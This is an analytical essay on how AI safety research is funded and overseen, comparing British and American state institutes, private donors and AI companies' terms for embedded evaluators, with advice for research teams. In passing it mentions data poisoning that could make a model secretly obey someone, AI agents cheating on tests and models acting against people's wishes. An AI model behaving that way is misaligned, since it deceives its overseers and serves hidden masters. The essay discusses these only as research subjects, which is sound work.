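In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object less to which risks receive money than to how much risk people come to accept once AI becomes a matter of national rivalry. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the technology industry.

The argument starts with nuclear engineering. Before engineers can show that a reactor is safe enough, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, proposed that a nuclear plant should expose people to a yearly risk of death of no more than about 1 in 10,000, roughly the risk they already accept in daily life. Starr thought that engineers should estimate the risk and that, in a democracy, the public and its representatives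 should decide whether to accept it.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no democratic body has set such a limit for AI, and that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have filled the gap. These groups use the race with China and what the researchers call speculative "existential" risks to justify adopting AI quickly, including in the armed forces. The groups also use safety-engineering terms, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", with weaker meanings. A military buyer may then believe that a system has met an established standard when nobody has set one.

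Some of this applies to AISI, although Khlaaf and Myers West do not discuss its grants. AISI has published several papers on safety cases, which it defines as structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. Engineers in older industries use the term similarly, but they normally argue that the risk is below an agreed limit. AISI can report that a model completed six out of ten simulated attacks. To compare this with a limit like Starr's, it would also need to know how often people would attempt such attacks, how many would succeed against real defences and how many people they would hurt. Parliament would then have to decide how much harm to accept.

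AISI could reasonably answer that it has to measure new abilities before anyone can set a limit, and that it has no power to set one itself. That answer works for research, but it is much weaker if a government uses the same tests to justify putting a model into a weapons system or a power station, which is what worries Khlaaf and Myers West most. AI Now gave a similar warning when Britain renamed AISI, saying that the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory signalled a turn towards military uses of AI.

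Alignment researchers may accept this argument about standards but not all its consequences. If funders treated loss of control as speculative, many of the Alignment Project's 60 grants would be hard to defend. The attack during AISI's test was far from a catastrophe, but it is one reason not to dismiss the risk.

The practical case for the security framing is that it brings in money and access. The British government's most recent increase in AISI's funding appeared in the Budget under the heading "AI Security". The Alignment Project launched with £15 million. Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. British access to American officials also rests partly on security ties. CEPA's *Britain sets AI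 safety standards* quotes a description of the two governments' partnership as "very robust" because Britain belongs to Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries.

In Washington, concern about security may have kept the institute open. Early in 2025, when job cuts threatened NIST, a former senior Commerce Department official told Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) that it might not matter much in the short term that the administration was "allergic" to the word "safety". The official was more worried about losing sight of what the most powerful models could do. That June the institute dropped "safety" from its name but continued its core mission with support from both parties, according to ARI. By May 2026 the administration, which had opposed guardrails, was signing new testing agreements with AI companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier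 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) attributed this to officials wanting to understand the models' security implications before release.

The claim that safety language could not have achieved this is weaker. In late 2024, when both institutes still had "safety" in their names, they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. CAISI's annual budget is $10 million, the same as its predecessor's. Models also became much better at finding software flaws during this period, and that alone might have persuaded ministers to spend more. The security framing probably helped in both countries, but it did not protect CAISI from pressure to stop publishing. A larger budget also doesn't answer Khlaaf and Myers West's objection, because more tests don't settle how much risk is acceptable.

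### How to test a funder

An applicant can do a reasonable check in a day or two, starting by collecting the funder's stated priorities from each of the past three or four years. Web archives often keep versions that the funder has replaced. Comparing the lists of topics is more useful than comparing the introductions, since officials can rewrite an introduction without changing what they fund.

The applicant should next sort the funder's awards by the risk each project addresses, not by the department that won the money. Sorted by department, 60 alignment projects can look like research on a dozen different problems. It helps to choose the categories before reading the list, so that the results don't influence them. Where the funder publishes the size of each grant, the applicant should total the money as well as count the projects, because ten small awards on one risk may total less than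 a single large one on another.

Publications show what the funder's own staff do and whether they release unwelcome results. AISI, for example, published 23 posts in 2024, one of which was specifically about cyber risks. From January to October 2026 it published about 40, of which roughly ten were mainly about cyberattacks, cyber defence or online fraud. Another eight or nine concerned models that act against people's wishes, or ways of overseeing them. Only two were in the "Human Influence" category, which contains the work on persuasion and flattery. That category had one post in 2024 and two in 2025, so its output has been steady but is a small part of the total.

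Counts like these can mislead, because one post may report a year's research and another a meeting. The number about cyber risks would also probably have grown as the models improved, whatever the institute was called. Long reports are a useful cross-check. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers both societal impacts and loss of control at some length, with about eight pages on the first and about five on the second, according to its contents page.

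But NIST's list of CAISI publications since the renaming includes assessments of Chinese models and work on the security of AI agents, statistical methods, the monitoring of systems in use and responses to incidents. It also includes work on how AI agents cheat on tests, which is a topic in alignment research.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier priorities | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with some work on misinformation and bias | Tests and guidelines for "trustworthy" AI, including safety and fairness |
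| Priorities in 2026 | Security, crime and risks from the models themselves | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and foreign AI systems |
| Awards | 60 Alignment Project grants, 20 Systemic Safety grants and the Challenge Fund | No published grant scheme, but unpaid research partnerships |
| Publications since the renaming | Cyber and biological risks, loss of control, persuasion and AI at work | Chinese models, agent security, testing methods and incident response |
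| Little or no visible work | Bias, freedom of speech and misuse by the British state | Fairness, persuasion by American models and misuse by the US government |

The last row matters most to an applicant whose subject appears in it. A gap may mean that nobody has proposed the work, in which case a good application could succeed, or that officials have rejected every such proposal. Funders rarely publish the proposals they turn down, so asking a few unsuccessful applicants what happened is often the only way to find out.

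### Risks that may go unfunded

A security institute is poorly placed to study misuse of AI by its own government. Officials could use AI to monitor protesters, decide who loses a welfare payment, or write political messages for millions of voters. A small group could also use it to take power, since an army or civil service that relies on AI needs fewer people who might refuse an illegal order. Governments normally describe security threats as coming from criminals, terrorists or foreign states, not from themselves. AISI's criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing in England and Wales, so a critical study of police AI could strain that partnership.

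None of the three awards described in AISI's announcement deals with misuse by the state, and neither of the Alignment Project's two questions covers it. AISI has published the full list of winners, which anyone planning a proposal on state misuse can search for related work. CAISI has no published grants to search. Its remit covers "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' AI systems, but does not mention political influence by the US government.

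Some research on this risk could still get security funding, because the technical problem is sometimes the same whoever the culprit is. AISI's findings on persuasion apply to a ministry's chatbot as much as to a foreign one. In 2025 AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training data to change its behaviour. Someone could use this method to make a model secretly obey a foreign spy or a domestic politician. A proposal to detect hidden loyalties in AI systems would fit the Alignment Project's second question, and the applicants wouldn't have to accuse anyone.

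That approach works less well when the harm depends on law and institutions. A detector for hidden loyalties would not flag a surveillance system that openly does what a minister ordered. Researchers studying that kind of harm need access to records, legal expertise and a funder that can tolerate unwelcome findings.

Research on discrimination has a similar problem, since the British government has told researchers to seek money for it elsewhere. The reliability of military AI is another likely gap. An institute that tests whether models can help attackers may learn little about how often models mislead the soldiers who use them, and defence ministries may classify what they know.

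Research on the funder's own policies can be awkward too. CAISI is supposed to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, so it might not welcome even a rigorous study that found such regulation prevented accidents.

A researcher whose subject is on the edge of a funder's remit should describe it plainly in an email before applying and ask whether it is in scope. This wastes very little time if the answer is no. If the subject is in scope, it is best to state the research question in the same words in the project description, especially under an agreement that lets the funder change the project's scope. An official who later wants the team to study something else will then at least have to ask for the change openly.

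## Comparing a state funder with a private donor

Public money can free researchers from depending on a few wealthy donors, but it usually comes with more rules, some of which still apply after the grant ends. Which funder is better depends on the work. The state's restrictions may hardly affect a group that proves theorems about learning systems, but a team investigating how the police use AI would probably be safer with a donor.

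### What private donors ask for

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, renews its multi-year awards one year at a time, so it can stop funding a project at each renewal without alleging a breach. A team funded under the AISI template has even less security, because the state can end the funding at any time with about six weeks' notice.

Some donors want much more say. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and the funder's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, and disclosed personal ties between Karnofsky and OpenAI staff. A board seat gives a donor a say in everything an organisation does, whereas no clause in the AISI template gives the state a say that broad.

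Donors can also abandon a subject. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, decided to stop funding several areas, and nobody working in those areas had a right to a hearing. A donor's investments can create a conflict of interest too. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the grantees study.

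American tax law adds terms that a donor can't waive. When a private foundation gives money to an organisation that isn't a public charity, it generally has to get the recipient's written promise to repay anything not spent on the grant's purpose, to report every year and not to use the grant for lobbying. A private grant to a small research company may therefore contain clauses much like AISI's.

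Recipients can lose money because of what the donor did. After FTX collapsed, a group of charities called Effective Ventures agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the non-profit METR, said it would return a $1.25 million grant.

### State and donor, point by point

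| | State funder | Private donor |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topics | Ministers and officials set priorities, usually in a public call | The donor or a few staff decide, sometimes without a call |
| Power to stop publication | Whatever the agreement allows, plus classification and export law | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Power to end funding | Often at short notice, and after a change of government or policy | Usually by not renewing. A gift already paid is fairly safe |
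| Penalties | Repayment, and prosecution for leaking secrets or breaking export law | Repayment and no further grants |
| Transparency to outsiders | Audit, questions from legislators and freedom-of-information law, with exemptions for security | Tax filings and whatever the donor chooses to publish |
| Right of appeal | Complaints procedures and courts, which can sometimes review the reasons for a decision | The courts, normally only for breach of contract |
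| Alternative funders | A few agencies, often under the same ministers | More organisations, though a handful supply much of the money |

Researchers who turn down a state grant avoid its contract terms but must still obey the state's laws. Wilfully breaking American export law can carry up to 20 years in prison, while a private donor whose terms are broken can do little more than sue for its money and refuse further funding.

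A state funder's transparency depends on which body holds the records. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers the Cabinet Office, which now includes AISI, but exempts information that the intelligence agencies supplied. Parliament left ARIA out of the Act. American private foundations must name their grant recipients in a public tax return, but a donor can stay anonymous by giving through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a sponsoring charity.

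Suing a state funder can work, but it is slow. In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants for research on diversity and misinformation. In June a federal judge in California ordered it and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. In August the Supreme Court, in a case about health research, let the NIH withhold hundreds of millions of dollars because the challengers had probably brought that part of their case in the wrong court. A laboratory can run out of money during a dispute over which court should hear its case. But recipients of private grants couldn't have brought the constitutional arguments, because the First Amendment restrains only governments.

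Some groups can raise private money more easily than others. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly twice the value of the Alignment Project's first round. But METR is one of the best-known organisations in the field, so its success is weak evidence of what a new three-person team could raise.

### AI companies as funders and gatekeepers

Companies help fund some of the research that the state selects. The UK government's July 2025 announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, named Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the Alignment Project's first backers, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits. OpenAI later added £5.6 million ($7.5 million). AISI now lists 16 members of the coalition.

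Companies also have influence because they decide who can examine their unreleased models. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside assessors "employee-like" access to internal systems. The terms that followed in October and November gave assessors more access than before, but also let the companies remove material from the assessors' reports.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company lets METR see it and publish conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what belongs in them.

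*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for assessors, which include time to fix findings before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the conditions. Transluce, a non-profit, takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI supplies the computing, approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) includes Apollo's terms.

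| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
| What the company can keep out | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
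| What assessors can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether their findings depended on it | How redactions affected their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected their conclusions |

A company's formal powers are a poor guide to how much it will remove. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything, but Anthropic redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, followed about two weeks later. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help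 other AI developers move faster. The most likely explanation is that the earlier reviewers had seen only Anthropic's own report, while the later team had seen far more that the company wanted to keep private.

Redactions don't always matter. Sato, who works at METR, listed what had been removed from the public version of its GPT-5 evaluation, mainly details of a checklist and some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had changed the conclusions. Readers couldn't check this for themselves. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments that outsiders can't inspect. The November assessment illustrates the difficulty, because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

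Restricted access can do more damage than a redaction. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

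By 4 December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too far to reach a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had taken the scope to be "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). The dispute is at least public, and Apollo Research describes its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). By contrast, someone working on a classified evaluation may be unable to say even that officials narrowed it.

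Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such arrangements don't provide real oversight, because Anthropic can take back any authority it grants and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR itself had disclosed those ties. Mowshowitz is more positive because OpenAI let assessors in voluntarily, but also thinks the company has fallen short of its promise. Both points are fair, since the assessments have already produced information that would otherwise have stayed inside the companies, but an assessor whose access depends on goodwill can't enforce anything.

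### Does mixed funding dilute influence?

Adding a funder makes a team safer if each funder can only withdraw its own money, but it makes the team less free to publish if each can also block a paper.

Suppose three funders each provide a third of a budget, and each has a 5% chance of strongly objecting to a particular paper. If any of them can block publication, the chance that someone blocks it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% under a single funder. If they can only withdraw their money, the team loses all its funding only when all three object, a 1 in 8,000 chance. These figures assume that the funders decide independently. Two agencies under one minister, or two AI companies that dislike the same proposed law, probably don't.

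A pooled fund with one agreement can avoid multiple vetoes, because the researchers answer to one body. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project would pay for about a dozen average-sized grants, so the fund could continue without it. The company might still influence the choice of projects, especially if AISI hopes for another contribution. Applicants should ask which funder's agreement they will sign, and whether any co-funder sees proposals before selection or drafts before publication.

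A project with separate agreements has to obey all of them. If a donor requires open release of the code and a company forbids it, careful wording in the paper won't satisfy both. The team has to resolve the conflict before signing or keep the two pieces of work separate.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees to the clearinghouse rather than choose their own auditors, so an auditor would have less reason to please the company it was examining. The proposal doesn't remove political influence, and it warns that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode the independence of federal agencies. Anthropic has set a target of 15 December for its own proposal on how governments could support embedded assessors,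 including their funding.

### Military money in physics and oceanography

Historians have argued since the 1980s about how funding from a security-minded state affects a science. In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Paul Forman argued that military money changed the direction of American physics as well as its size. He drew on spending figures, the records of laboratories and advisory committees, and the problems physicists took up after the Second World War, when the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for most federally funded physics in universities. Physicists thought they were getting the military to pay for research they would have chosen anyway. Forman thought they were deceiving themselves, and that the field had turned towards techniques and devices the military could use. One example was the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, which Charles Townes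 conceived in 1951 while in Washington for a meeting of a navy advisory committee on very short radio waves.

Daniel Kevles's reply to Forman, *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990), uses budgets and the record of research policy from 1945 to 1956 to show how physics became part of the national security system, especially after the Korean War began. Kevles therefore accepts much of Forman's account of who paid and why, but he rejects the idea that the military diverted physics from its true path, because he thinks a science has no natural course.

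In *Science on a Mission* (2021), Naomi Oreskes studied the effects of military funding without knowing what scientists would otherwise have done. She used letters, institutional archives and interviews to examine the oceanographers whom the US Navy funded during the Cold War. The navy hunted submarines by listening for them, so it needed to understand how sound travels through water. Its funding produced a great deal of good physical oceanography but much less knowledge of the ocean as a habitat. The navy also classified detailed measurements of the sea floor, which held back scientists trying to work out how the continents move.

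The oceanographers' neglect of marine life caused them trouble in the 1990s, when some of them planned to measure ocean warming by sending loud, low-frequency sounds across the sea. Biologists and members of the public asked what the noise would do to whales. The oceanographers had spent their careers treating the ocean as a carrier of sound, and the strength of the opposition surprised them.

Kevles's objection applies to AI safety too. A few philanthropists shaped much of the independent research before governments became involved, so a security institute that changes the agenda is replacing their preferences with the government's. Forman's argument is a reason to look at methods as well as subjects. A test of whether a model can break into a network gives officials a number to act on this year, whereas a theory of why models deceive people may give them nothing for a decade. Oreskes's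 approach would be to look for subjects missing from the funded research, and some, such as misuse of AI by the state, are already apparent from the record of awards.

The comparison with the Cold War is limited because military patrons dominated American physics, while AISI is one funder among several. The AI companies today look more like the navy in oceanography, which controlled ships and data as well as money. A researcher who worries about the kind of self-deception Forman described should probably worry about company access at least as much as about public grants.

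### Which funder is safer?

Defenders of public funding argue first that it is more accountable. Ministers answer to a legislature and eventually to voters, auditors examine the accounts, and courts can overturn an unlawful decision. A billionaire can stop funding a field after one conversation and owes nobody an explanation. AI safety also involves the political question of how much risk a society should accept, which an elected government has a much better claim to answer than a donor or a company.

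The opposing view is that a funder's power matters more than its accountability. A donor can stop paying, but only a state can classify a finding, refuse a visa or prosecute the person who publishes. Some duties last for life once a researcher has seen secret material. The state can also use the research in ways the researchers would never have agreed to. The institutions that should restrain the state work badly on security matters, where restraint matters most, because "national security" is a recognised ground for refusing to explain. The requests for the American framework on testing AI models produced first redacted material and then nothing.

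A third position holds that the number of funders available to a researcher matters more than whether they are public or private. However well-meaning the funder, a researcher with only one realistic source of money has to accept a bad clause that a researcher with five could turn down. On this view, FTX's collapse and the pause in CAISI's public reports did harm for the same reason, because too many people relied on one institution.

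People who hold these views disagree about values and also about facts, such as how often oversight corrects a bad decision in time to help the researcher. The American cases of 2025 and 2026 are discouraging, but AISI has been willing to publish embarrassing findings, which suggests that a public body can behave well without a court order.

People also dispute how much legal exposure comes from taking government money. Refusing a grant gives little protection if the state can restrict a result whoever paid for it, but a lot if most restrictions come from the grant agreement or from access to government information. The second case is closer to the truth for unclassified work on public models, and a researcher can remove much of the risk by negotiating the agreement.

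The third position depends on whether the funders are really independent and whether a team could replace one before it ran out of money for salaries, so it is the most useful of the three for ordinary research, where a team mainly lacks money. It is much weaker where the team needs a particular unreleased model, because donors can't provide access to a system that one company owns.

### Three teams

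The first example is a group of four mathematicians who want to prove when an AI system's training will make it honest. They use no secret information or unreleased models, so the state's legal powers will rarely affect them. Public money suits them if the agreement leaves them free to publish. Their main risk is that the funder suddenly ends the grant or tells them to work on something more practical. A modest private gift could cover a few months' salaries if that happened. The gift should support the group in general rather than the same project, because AISI's template lets the state block additional funding for a project it pays for.

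A team that tests unreleased models has to deal with the company that makes them, whoever funds the work. If the team needs only the model, it will usually face fewer restrictions with donor money and a direct agreement with the company than under a government contract, because it will have one reviewer instead of two. It should take no fee from the company, insist on the right to report refused requests and the effect of redactions, and check that it can publish on internal-only models, which Transluce can't. If the test needs classified material, such as the right answers to questions about nuclear weapons, the team will have to work under government rules even if a donor pays.

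Choosing a funder is hardest for a team studying how its own government misuses AI, for example to monitor protesters. A security institute that works closely with the police would be a poor funder even if its officials mean well, because they could end the grant without giving a reason. An arm's-length research council is better, but the NSF's cancellations show that ministers' priorities can influence such bodies too. Money from a foreign government would let critics dismiss the findings as foreign propaganda, and the team might have to register if that government directed attempts to influence policy.

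That leaves private donors, but the government can put pressure on them too. Some have business with the government, and a foundation may worry about its tax status. The team would do best with two or three donors whose fortunes come from different industries and who have no power over publication. Before accepting the money, it should ask each donor whether they would keep paying if a minister complained.
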